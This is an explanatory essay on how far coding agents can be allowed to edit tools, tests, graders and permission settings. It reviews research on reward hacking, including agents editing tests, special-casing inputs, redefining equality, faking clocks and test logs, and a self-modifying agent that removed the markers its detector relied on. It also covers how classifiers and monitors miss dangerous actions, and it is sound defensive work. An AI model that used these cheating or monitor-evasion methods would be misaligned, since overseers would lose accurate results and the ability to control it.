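Web agents allow a more direct comparison, because researchers have built both kinds of tool for the same websites. In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested five models with three existing systems on WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites. Hybrid-Agent gives the model human-written functions that communicate with each site directly. In WALT and SkillWeaver, a model explores a site beforehand and writes functions that carry out sequences of clicks and typing. GPT-5-mini wrote the functions for WALT, and the older GPT-4o wrote those for SkillWeaver. The table gives success rates without and then with the tools for three of the five models.

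| Model using the tools | Written by people (Hybrid-Agent) | Written by GPT-5-mini (WALT) | Written by GPT-4o (SkillWeaver) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.5% → 49.9% | 52.9% → 50.9% | 39.2% → 37.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.3% → 38.9% | 46.2% → 46.0% | 26.0% → 27.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.1% → 22.5% | 24.4% → 28.6% | 11.0% → 13.1% |

The human-written tools helped every model by at least 12 points. Model-written tools helped mainly when the model using them was weaker than the one that wrote them. GPT-5-nano gained from both sets of model-written tools, GPT-5-mini gained nothing on average from the tools it had written itself, and GPT-5 did slightly worse with either set. Cai and colleagues used a similar arrangement in 2023, with GPT-4 writing the tools and a weaker model using them.

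Lou and colleagues then had different models write the tools for two of the sites. GPT-5 barely gained from its own tools, moving from 43.4% to 44.5% on one site and from 47.4% to 48.2% on the other. GPT-5-mini improved on one site with its own tools and got worse on the other, but improved on both with GPT-5's. These results suggest that an agent will benefit little from writing its own tools, because those tools don't come from a stronger model.

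Human-written tools have an advantage partly because they bypass the web pages and communicate with the site's own programming interface, which is more reliable than clicking. The systems also have different baselines. GPT-5 scored higher in WALT without any tools (52.9%) than in Hybrid-Agent with them (49.9%), so good tools can matter less than the rest of the harness. The models also wrote their tools before seeing the tasks. Many of SkillWeaver's functions were written to perform a long, specific sequence of actions, and the agents never called a large share of them.

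*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap for skills, which are mainly written instructions. The benchmark has 87 tasks, with skills that human experts have reviewed. A separate test on three combinations of harness and model replaced these with skills the agent wrote itself. One session read the task and wrote the skills without solving it, and a fresh session then used them to attempt the task.

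| Harness and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Reviewed skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Every agent performed worse with skills it had written itself than with no skills. The size of the loss is uncertain, since *SoK* (2026) cites an average of only 1.3 points from an earlier edition of the benchmark.

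The researchers read a small sample of the attempts to find out why. In Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skills in 10 of 12 attempts. That explains why the skills didn't help, but an unopened file shouldn't lower a score by 11 points, so part of the loss remains unexplained. In Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes used up effort that the task needed. Elsewhere, the agent followed its own skill, but the skill was wrong. In a task about a 3D scan, the agent in the first session assumed that the measurements were in millimetres and wrote a conversion into a script. In the second session, the agent ran the script without questioning it and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The reviewed skill warned against that assumption, although the researchers later changed the task's checker to also accept answers that assumed millimetres.

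The reviewed skills helped most where they contained information the models lacked. In a task about flood risk, the skill named the statistical distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for flood frequency, and the average success rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5%. A model writing its own skill might look that method up or discover it by trial and error, but in this test it had to write the skill before attempting the task, so it could use only the information it already had. Live-SWE-agent, by contrast, wrote its MARC reader while working on the issue. This difference in timing may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies.

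### When a fixed toolset is enough

A fixed toolset matches or beats self-written tools when people can foresee which operations the agent will need. The websites in WebArena offer a known range of actions, and tools that cover those actions helped every model. A fixed set also suits smaller models. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compared a harness that offers only a shell with OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with the shell-only harness and 54.7% with Codex, while its smallest version, GPT-5.4-nano, scored 37.4% and 52.1%. The two harnesses may differ in more than their tools, but the small model gained about 15 points from a harness that people had built with care, whereas an earlier small model lost 30 points when it had to make its own tools.

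A capable model often needs no fixed tools beyond the shell and the programs that come with it. When Mak and colleagues added their catalogue of tools to the shell, scores didn't detectably improve. They recommend a shell alone where an operator can isolate the agent, and a fixed catalogue where security or compliance rules require one. Based on their figures, choosing the catalogue over the shell may reduce performance a lot in software work and very little in legal work.

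Some evidence points the other way. *VESTA* (2026) describes an agent that fits statistical models to data. In a test on 50 difficult examples, the agent did better when it could write new tools, even if it started with a toolkit written by experts. The new tools added to that toolkit more than they duplicated it. This was a small test in one narrow field, but experts would struggle to prepare for every case in that field because each dataset can need something slightly different. *OpenSage* (2026) also reports that its agent did substantially worse on security tasks without its tools. That experiment removed both the human-written toolkit and the ability to make new tools at the same time, so it can't show which mattered.

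In the date-import job, the scratch parser resembles the MARC reader. Nobody could have known that the agent would need to list every ambiguous date in a file from Leeds, and a short script does it quickly. The agent could also type the same lines into the shell without saving them, so a rule that allows the shell but forbids new scripts would prevent little. Deleting the parser when the task ends would sacrifice little, since most of its benefit comes during the task.

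None of these experiments measured what an agent gains by editing a tool that other people rely on. Live-SWE-agent revised its own scripts, and Yunjue Agent merged functions it had written. Without such evidence, the case for letting an agent edit the shared import script is that the job will keep failing until somebody changes the script or the way the job calls it. Even so, the agent can do most of the work on a private copy. It can switch the copy to day-first dates, run it on the Leeds file and compare the results with the supplier's sample. It doesn't need to change the shared script until the repair is ready, and by then a person has a tested change to review.

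## Protecting tests, graders and logs from edits

Anyone who reviews the agent's repair will rely heavily on the test result, so the test needs more protection than the script it checks. If the agent breaks the import script, someone finds out when a test fails or the nightly job stops, but editing the test to match the broken script removes the failure message that would have warned them. Editing a grader, timer or log can likewise raise the measured result without improving the work, and can remove the evidence that something is wrong.

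**Reward hacking** means scoring well by exploiting the measure instead of doing the intended work. An agent can do this by editing the checker, but it can also write code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer, so locking the test file solves only part of the problem.

### An honest correction and a hidden failure

An agent is sometimes right to edit a test. Suppose the test for the Leeds supplier covers two dates from its sample file, and whoever wrote the test copied the correct dates from the supplier's delivery notes but mistyped one. A careful agent repairs the script, finds that the mistyped date still fails, and corrects that date in the test. A careless agent leaves the script reading the month first and changes the expected dates to match the script's output. The table shows one edit by each agent.

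| Agent | Date in the file | Script's output | Expected date in the test | Delivery note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 07/04/2026 | 7 April | 7 May → 7 April | 7 April |
| Careless | 03/04/2026 | 4 March | 3 April → 4 March | 3 April |

Both edits replace the expected date with the date the script produced, which makes a failing test pass. A reviewer who compares the old and new versions of the test can't tell the two edits apart without the delivery note, which isn't in the repository.

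Allowing agents to correct faulty tests would mean trusting careless agents as well as careful ones. But a flat ban would leave a careful agent unable to finish its task when its script works but fails a faulty test.

### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) studied what agents do when a test is wrong. It took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter their tests to contradict the written task descriptions.

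The researchers made two versions of every task. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong. For example, a function that should find two matching numbers in a range has to return three. The "conflicting" version keeps the original check and adds one that contradicts it, so one check requires an error message to name one attribute and the other requires the same message to name a different one. To confirm that the SWE-bench tasks were impossible, the researchers ran the altered tests on the accepted human repair and on the unrepaired code, and dropped any task where either passed. That left 349 tasks in each version, plus 103 puzzles that did not go through this check.

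The prompt told the agent to follow the description, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to modify the tests. Any pass therefore meant the agent had disobeyed, so an ideal agent would score zero. The agent could read and write the test files and submit up to ten times, and it received a report of the failed tests after each attempt.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting tasks, it passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Agents cheated much less on the puzzles, which involve a single function instead of a whole repository, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. More capable models generally cheated more, although Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Agents cheated more often on the impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones, so difficulty did not drive the cheating.

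The models also cheated in different ways. On the conflicting tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheating runs. GPT-5 and o3 used a mixture of four methods:

- editing the tests
- writing code that detects the test's exact input and returns the expected answer
- counting calls, so that the same question gets a different answer the second time
- redefining equality, so that a value counts as equal to things it doesn't equal

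GPT-5 used the last of these on a test that required an error code to equal two different strings. It wrote a new kind of error code that compared equal to every string. Because GPT-5 didn't edit the test file, a reviewer looking only for edited tests would have missed the workaround.

### What changed when the tests were hidden or read-only

Zhong and colleagues then varied the agent's access to the tests on the SWE-bench tasks. This is the closest available experiment on write permission for checkers. They also ran the original, solvable tasks to see how much each restriction reduced performance.

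| Access to the tests | Cheating on impossible tasks | Performance on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write | 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Opus 4.1, 49% for o3 (conflicting version) | 83% on average across the models |
| Read-only | Lower, especially for Opus 4.1, but other methods of cheating remained | About as good as with full access |
| Hidden | Near zero for every model | Worse than with full access |

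Read-only access helped most with Opus 4.1 because that model cheated mainly by editing tests. It did less to prevent special-casing code or redefining equality, which need no write access to the test file. Hiding the tests stopped nearly all cheating, since an agent cannot tailor its code to a test it hasn't seen. The few remaining passes mostly came from agents that had written unusually accommodating code to handle unexpected tests, which is hardly cheating.

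Hiding tests lowers performance because a written description rarely covers everything. A visible test can show the agent which error message or date format people want. But the true loss may be smaller than the drop in score suggests. Zhong and colleagues examined suspicious runs on the original tasks and found that most were real cheating, so some of the lost points may have come from cheating.

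The experiment is a limited guide to setting permissions. The 54% figure is not an estimate of how often GPT-5 would cheat in ordinary work, because every task contained a faulty test, whereas most tests in a working repository are presumably sound. The harness also put the agents under unusual pressure. The prompt included an instruction to stop if they found a faulty test, but the harness required a fixed number of turns, with no way to leave, and kept returning failures.

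The researchers enforced the read-only arm by restoring any modified tests before scoring, rather than by blocking the edits. The arm therefore shows what happens when edits to tests don't count. An agent whose edits were refused outright might have behaved differently, perhaps by looking for another route to the file.

Some of the "cheating" was also fairly benign. In one task from the scikit-learn library, the altered test required two names to refer to different objects when they should have referred to the same one. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the condition and explained why in a comment. The agent was right about the code, and its only mistake was making the edit after the prompt had forbidden it. Counting this as a violation makes sense for measuring obedience, but the edit is like the careful agent's in the date example, and an agent should propose such an edit to a person.

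### Instructions and monitors leave gaps

A simpler safeguard would be to tell the agent not to cheat. All of the prompts that Zhong and colleagues compared banned modifying the tests, but GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting puzzles fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt also included instructions to stop on finding a faulty test and not to shape its code around the tests. With the same instructions, o3 still cheated on 33% of the puzzles. The instructions had less effect in full repositories, where GPT-5 cheated on 66% of conflicting tasks with a loose prompt and 54% with the strict one.

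Newer models show a similar pattern. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity exercises and found that the strictest instructions cut cheating by about three-quarters. Eight models still cheated under those instructions, and the instructions increased cheating in four.

A very small experiment suggests that some measured cheating comes from instructions that the model could reasonably read another way. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra played chess in an evaluation of "your ability" while a chess engine was available in the same environment. The model used the engine in all 20 attempts. After Hoang added a definition saying that ability meant the model's own reasoning, it used the engine in none of five. "Make the tests pass" is similarly ambiguous, and an operator can easily replace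 it with "repair the import and report any test that looks wrong".

A second model that reviews the agent's work afterwards catches much of the cheating but still misses a lot. In ImpossibleBench, Claude models acting as monitors detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one task, the agent was supposed to stop a Django component from using outdated option names, but the altered test expected the outdated name to take priority. The agent wrote code to match the test and justified it as backward compatibility. The monitor accepted this explanation, even though the result contradicted the purpose of the task.

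Asking the agent whether it cheated is even less reliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

### An agent that rewrote its own code

Locking the checker's files may not be enough if the checker depends on evidence that the agent can alter. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system that rewrites its own tools, is a clear example. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with benchmark scores.

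The system starts with one coding agent, which has a shell and a simple editing tool, and keeps an archive of that agent and all its working descendants. In each round, it selects an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. A model uses that agent's benchmark logs to propose a new feature, which the agent then writes into its own code. The system tests the result on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. These changes happen between rounds of testing, whereas Live-SWE-agent changes its tools during a task.

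After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks it attempted, up from 20.0% for the original. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same, so the gain came from better tools and working methods. One descendant could view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, and another could replace a single passage without overwriting the rest of the file. Later agents made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best.

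Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the agents had simply learned the quirks of one benchmark. They tested the best agent from the SWE-bench run on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages that was not used in that run. It scored 28.9%, against 14.2% for the original agent. A test that the system has never optimised against gives much better evidence of real improvement than the score it was optimising.

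The agents could rewrite their own code but not the process that selected parents and maintained the archive. They went from 20% to 50% without being able to change that process.

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's account of a system it developed with the University of British Columbia, describes an agent that wrote a fake record of unit tests all passing when none had run. The record became part of the model's input on later turns, so the agent treated its changes as tested. Zhang and colleagues call this a hallucination and found that it tended to happen when the input had grown very long. A hallucination needn't involve any intent to deceive, but the record would still have misled a person who trusted it.

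The researchers then asked the system to solve this problem. They had code write special markers to the record whenever a tool ran. If the model later produced those markers in its own text, it was imitating a tool call, and a detector would lower the agent's score. One line of agents made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored 2.0 after only two changes because it had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could then keep inventing tool results without setting off the detector, because it had no markers to copy.

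The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they found that this kind of gaming was more frequent when the code was visible. But the markers came from code that the agents could edit, so an agent could defeat the detector without seeing it. A grader that counted rejected rows would have the same weakness if it used a log written by the import script, because an agent could guarantee a perfect score by removing the line that logs a rejection.

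Zhang and colleagues discovered the change because the archive kept every version of every agent. These records made it possible to trace the source of the false score, though they did not prevent it.

### Cheating rates in late 2026

The best models cheat much less now than when these experiments were run. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which each model cheated while completing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In early December 2026, the share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, but 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

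The range across all 20 models is wider. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The estimates are fairly rough, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

These rates cover much more than edits to tools. Gray Swan counts tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software builds deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. That is a serious failure, but no test or log changed, and write protection on checkers would not have prevented it. An operator therefore can't use the overall rate to estimate how often a model would edit a test,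 or how much write protection would help.

User reports suggest that test tampering is a small part of what goes wrong with agents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 publicly posted complaints about agents, of which a language model labelled 45 as test tampering. Nobody has verified the incidents, and users can only report tampering that they noticed.

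A low average rate of cheating also depends on the setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments on about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. After seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. A team that runs several agents on one repository should therefore keep rejected fixes that tamper with tests out of the other agents' view.

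The case for protecting tests and graders holds even if agents rarely cheat. If agents cheated on 1% of repairs, a team that accepts 500 repairs a month would accept about five bad ones, all with passing tests.

### Keeping the authoritative checker out of reach

Zhong and colleagues recommend hiding tests from the agent or making them read-only where that is feasible. An operator can go a step further by separating the tests that the agent works with from the ones that decide whether to accept its work. For the date import, the arrangement would run as follows:

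1. The team keeps the official tests, their expected dates and the program that runs them in a place where the agent cannot write.
2. The agent receives its own copy of the repository, tests included. It can run those tests as often as it likes, add new ones and even change them.
3. When the agent finishes, the harness takes only the import script from the copy and puts it beside the official tests on a clean machine.
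4. A separate process runs the tests and writes the result to a log that the agent cannot edit.
5. Any changes that the agent made to its copy of the tests go to a person as proposals.

Under this arrangement, if the careless agent changes 3 April to 4 March, its own copy of the test passes but the official one still fails. The operating system has to enforce the separation because the harness's own rules leave gaps. Step 3 also needs a filter, because a submission command like Live-SWE-agent's would include an edited test with the repair.

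The protection has to cover everything that can change a test's outcome. For example, pytest, a test runner that many Python projects use, automatically loads a file named `conftest.py` from the folders it tests. An agent that can add this file can alter how the tests run without editing them. Timers need protection too. According to Zhong and colleagues, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that models such as o3 had replaced the function that tells the time to fool a scoring system. If the agent's code runs in the same process as the checker, it can interfere with the clock, or with how the checker decides whether two values are equal, even when every file is locked.

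Running the import script in its own process avoids much of this. The script can read the Leeds file and write its results as plain text, which the checker then compares with the expected dates. An object coded to compare as equal to everything loses that property once it is written out as the characters `2026-04-03`. The checker should also time the script with its own clock and keep its own record of which rows went in and came out.

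None of these measures prevents special-cased code. An agent could add a line to the script that returns 3 April whenever `03/04/2026` appears in a Leeds file, and the official test would pass. Testing a few dates that the agent has never seen would expose this. Keeping most tests visible and a few hidden should still guide agents while making it harder to write code for the tests alone, although ImpossibleBench did not try this mixture.

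Old runs are also worth searching for cheating that the checker missed. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, built a tool that uses AI to search its past evaluation transcripts for such cases. A simpler check is to compare each test file's content hash before and after a run. A changed hash shows that the file was edited, but a person still has to judge whether the edit was a correction or a cover-up.

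Someone has to maintain the separate checker and provide a clean machine for each run. The bigger drawback is that these protections delay legitimate changes to tests, which are common in software work. If the company decides to store dates in a new format, every expected value changes, and a correct update to the script will fail the official tests until a person approves new ones. The protections may be more trouble than they are worth for a throwaway prototype, but for a nightly job that writes to a live database, a short wait is usually better than weeks of wrong dates.

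The agent also needs a way to report a faulty test. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by submitting a message that asked for human help. On the 349 conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Performance on the original tasks dropped only slightly. Opus 4.1's cheating rate changed much less, but the lock was most effective against that model's test editing, so a reporting option works best alongside the lock.

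For the date import, a useful report would identify the row, the test's expected date and the reason for doubting it. The careful agent could submit its repaired script and add that the test's expected date for `07/04/2026` is 7 May, while the supplier's delivery note gives 7 April. A person can check the note in a minute, correct the official test and rerun it.

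## Protecting permission settings and checking risky actions

In the date-import job, the file listing what the agent may do without asking also needs protection. A bad edit to the import script produces wrong dates, and an edited test hides them. An added permission rule affects every action the agent takes afterwards, even though it neither produces wrong dates nor hides them.

### How one added rule affects every later action

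Suppose the agent changes the settings file to allow all database commands so that it can see how the database stores earlier orders from Leeds. Reading those orders may be harmless, but the change also lets the agent delete rows, in this task and in later ones.

A permission settings file cannot firmly limit an agent that can edit it freely, because the agent can add a rule allowing an action and then take that action. Firm limits have to be set somewhere the agent cannot write, such as an organisation's managed settings, which Anthropic says other settings files cannot override.

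Some other files carry a similar risk. Git, the version-control program, can run scripts called hooks at set moments, such as before each commit. Shells, editors and package managers also have configuration files that can start programs. If an agent puts code in one of these files, the code may run later, outside the agent's sandbox and with the access of the person who makes a commit or opens a terminal. For this reason, OpenAI's *Permissions* recommends treating writes to scripts, package-manager hooks and shell startup files as sensitive.

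Telling the agent not to change its permissions protects them much less than preventing it from doing so. The agent may decide that the instruction doesn't apply, as some agents did when they edited tests against explicit orders. The instruction can also be lost when a conversation grows too long and the harness replaces earlier parts with a summary. Anthropic's *Permission modes* warns that this can remove a limit the user stated, and recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee. A sandbox is stronger still. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the sandbox's limits also cover the programs that Codex starts, such as Git, package managers and test runners.

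### The folders that Codex keeps read-only

By default, Codex can write anywhere in its workspace, which consists of the current folder and temporary folders such as `/tmp`. It has no network access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists three exceptions to the write access:

- `.git`, which holds the repository's history and its Git hooks
- `.agents`, which can hold skills
- `.codex`, which holds the project's own settings for Codex

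The operating system makes everything inside the `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders read-only. In some repositories, `.git` is a small file that points to a folder elsewhere, and Codex protects that folder too. The documented protection for `.agents` and `.codex` applies only when the folders exist, so an operator who relies on it should create them first.

OpenAI locked `.codex` before letting projects keep settings there. The developers' note on that change describes an automated test checking that writes to the settings file and to a Git hook fail. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that the writable workspace was still the default at the end of August 2026, and that newer versions on Linux block access to a path when they cannot determine whether the policy allows it.

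Because `git commit` writes to the `.git` folder, locking that folder makes the command fail inside the sandbox, and Codex has to ask for permission, as OpenAI says in its note on the original change. An agent that has repaired the import script therefore can't commit the repair by itself. A developer affected by this wrote in *Safer local Git autonomy for sandboxed Codex without broad .git write access* that it pushes users towards running Git by hand, repeatedly approving the same thing or granting broader permissions than they want. The developer built a small service that lets the agent perform a few Git operations, including commits of named files, without making `.git` writable. This reduces the number of approvals, but someone has to maintain the service. Users also have to trust it because, according to OpenAI, the sandbox rules for commands don't govern services of this kind.

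Locking `.codex` is less disruptive, because people rarely need to change a project's agent settings in the middle of a task. When they do, they can edit the file themselves or approve a single change.

Operators can also define their own permission profiles. OpenAI advises building on the standard workspace profile, which keeps `.codex` read-only unless the operator overrides it. A profile can make more folders read-only, such as a folder of tests. If the operating system cannot enforce a policy, Codex refuses to run the command. This can be a nuisance on Windows, where the weaker of the two sandboxes does not support every combination of writable and read-only folders.

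Docker's sandbox takes the opposite approach and, according to Docker's *Workspace trust*, lets an agent change any file in the workspace, including Git hooks and editor settings. By default, the changes appear on the user's machine immediately, and Docker tells users to review them as they would a contribution from a stranger. This approach lets commits work normally, but the protection depends on the reviewer knowing where to look. Git doesn't track the scripts in `.git/hooks`, so a changed hook would not appear in the usual comparison of old and new files.

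### Claude Code's protected paths

Claude Code protects many more files than Codex does. The list in *Permission modes* includes `.git`, Claude Code's own `.claude` folder, the editor folders `.vscode` and `.idea`, shell startup files, and settings for package managers and build tools. It also includes `.mcp.json`, which lists services Claude can connect to, and any settings file the user named when starting the session. A few places inside `.claude` are not protected, such as the notes Claude keeps as memory.

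What happens to a write depends on the permission mode, which determines what Claude can do without asking. The table combines the current documentation with the fuller list in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* (September 2026).

| Mode | Ordinary edit in the project | Write to a protected path |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Accept edits | Goes ahead | Asks the user |
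| Auto | Goes ahead | A second model reviews it |
| Don't ask | Refuses, unless a rule allows it | Refuses |
| Bypass permissions | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

Claude also has a plan mode, in which it proposes changes before making any. In this mode, writes to protected paths go to the second model or the user, but they proceed without this step in a terminal session where the user has made bypass mode available.

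An ordinary allow rule cannot permit writes to a protected path, because Claude Code checks the path before it reads the allow rules. But when Claude Code asks the user to approve a write to `.claude`, the prompt can include an option to allow all edits in that folder for the rest of the session. A user might choose this option to let Claude update one harmless file, which would also let it edit the permission settings.

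In a session started with the `--restricted` flag, the second model cannot approve writes to protected paths. The `blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories` setting prevents the editing tools from changing settings files in any mode. Deny rules also apply in every mode, including bypass.

These protections sometimes interrupt legitimate work. A user in Manual or Accept edits mode has to approve a trivial change to an editor setting, and an unattended job in Don't ask mode fails if it needs to update a package manager's configuration. Anthropic says that version 2.1.160 added prompts before writes to more files that can run code, even when the user had chosen to accept edits automatically.

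The operating system enforces Codex's short list of protected paths, while the harness enforces Claude Code's longer one. Codex's defaults do not cover editor folders or package-manager settings, so operators who want to protect those have to add them to a profile. In Claude Code, operators also need the separate sandbox for shell commands to stop scripts that open a protected file directly. Anthropic says operators can configure that sandbox with additional paths that commands may not write to.

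### What a project's settings file can choose

A repository can contain a `.claude/settings.json` file. The file's author might be a colleague, a stranger whose project the user has just downloaded, or an agent in an earlier session. If the file could select any permission mode, opening the project would be enough to switch off permission prompts.

Claude Code ignores a request for auto or bypass mode in a project's settings files. To use bypass mode, a user has to choose it when starting the session or in the settings in their home folder, unless an administrator has chosen it for them. Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* (2026) dates the restriction on bypass mode to 1 September 2026. Teams that want everyone to start in one of these modes can't set this by adding a line to the shared repository.

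A project can still start a session in Accept edits mode. Claude can then edit files in the project, and move or delete most of them, without asking.

If a project requests bypass mode, Claude Code starts the session in Manual. It also ignores a project's request for auto mode, but the session can now start in auto mode anyway. Anthropic says that in this case Claude Code uses its built-in default instead of the mode chosen in the user's home folder. Since version 2.1.283, that default has been auto mode for most interactive sessions. By this description, a user who chose Manual in their home folder could open such a project and find the session in auto mode. The user can prevent this by selecting Manual with a flag at startup, and an administrator can prevent it by disabling auto mode.

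### What auto mode reviews

In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews risky actions before they run, in place of the user. Claude Code handles each action in this order, with a few exceptions:

1. It applies the deny, ask and allow rules. It first sets aside allow rules that are broad enough to permit almost anything, such as a rule for every Python command.
2. It lets Claude read files and make ordinary edits in the project without review.
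3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands, network requests and writes to protected paths.

If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an unattended run, the blocked action doesn't happen and Claude carries on.

In the date-import job, Claude could save its parser in the project without review, but running it would normally require the classifier's approval. The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, including the call that contains the parser's code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the classifier is instructed to judge a saved script by what it does, regardless of how the command that runs it looks.

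The classifier does not receive Claude's explanations, because a persuasive one might win approval for a bad action. It also does not receive the contents of files and web pages that Claude has read, because they could include hostile instructions. Without this text, the classifier sometimes can't determine where Claude got a detail. For example, if Claude cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether Claude found the name in a list or made it up. When Anthropic tried including both kinds of text, the classifier did worse on real cases where Claude had gone too far.

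By default, the classifier blocks the agent from changing its own permission configuration. Anthropic groups this with disabling logs and installing new access keys, as actions that make a system harder to monitor or defend. The current list of blocked actions also includes Claude sending keystrokes to its own interface, writing to its session records, and starting another agent with neither human approval nor a sandbox.

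Auto mode does much less to protect supplied tools and tests. If the shared import script is in the project, Claude can edit it without the classifier's review. It can also change 3 April to 4 March in the test. Anthropic allows this because people can review such edits through version control. The default block list covers disabling a test that guards security, but not one that checks date formats. Narrow allow rules, such as one for `npm test`, also stay in force after Claude edits the code the command runs.

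Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review, but it reviews only actions that already need approval, mainly those that would leave the sandbox. In OpenAI's example of 10,000 actions from internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After a denial, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. In manual mode, each of the 720 would have interrupted someone. OpenAI does not say how many of the 713 approvals were correct, so the example shows how much a sandbox reduces the need for review but not how reliable the reviewer is.

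### How often the classifier makes mistakes

Anthropic introduced auto mode partly because of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts stop reading them carefully. In March 2026, it reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably for safe actions, so the figure alone isn't proof that people were careless.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, tuned to block uncertain cases, gives a yes or no answer. If it flags an action, the model evaluates the action again with more careful reasoning. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions.

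| Actions | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, Claude tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, such as by using a credential it happened to find. This row is the most relevant to permission settings, because an agent that adds a rule to get its task done is probably being overeager.

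The second stage reduced unnecessary blocks from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 calls, but it also let more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the repository's history.

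The 17% figure represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. The figures come from an older classifier, and by November the default model for the task had changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.

### Comparing people with the classifier

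A 17% miss rate looks less bad when compared with how many dangerous actions people miss. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

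The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Given the same set of commands, auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that it allowed. Neither stopped the remaining 110, about one in ten.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline is stronger evidence of approval fatigue than the high acceptance rate, because every command in the comparison was dangerous.

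The experiment probably overstates the difference for careful users. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it was damaged, so they had less reason to read the prompt than a developer whose own database is at risk. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. Even so, a gap of 75 percentage points is hard to explain by low motivation alone. Detection also fell over a session, which is a reason to doubt any policy that relies on dozens of approvals a day.

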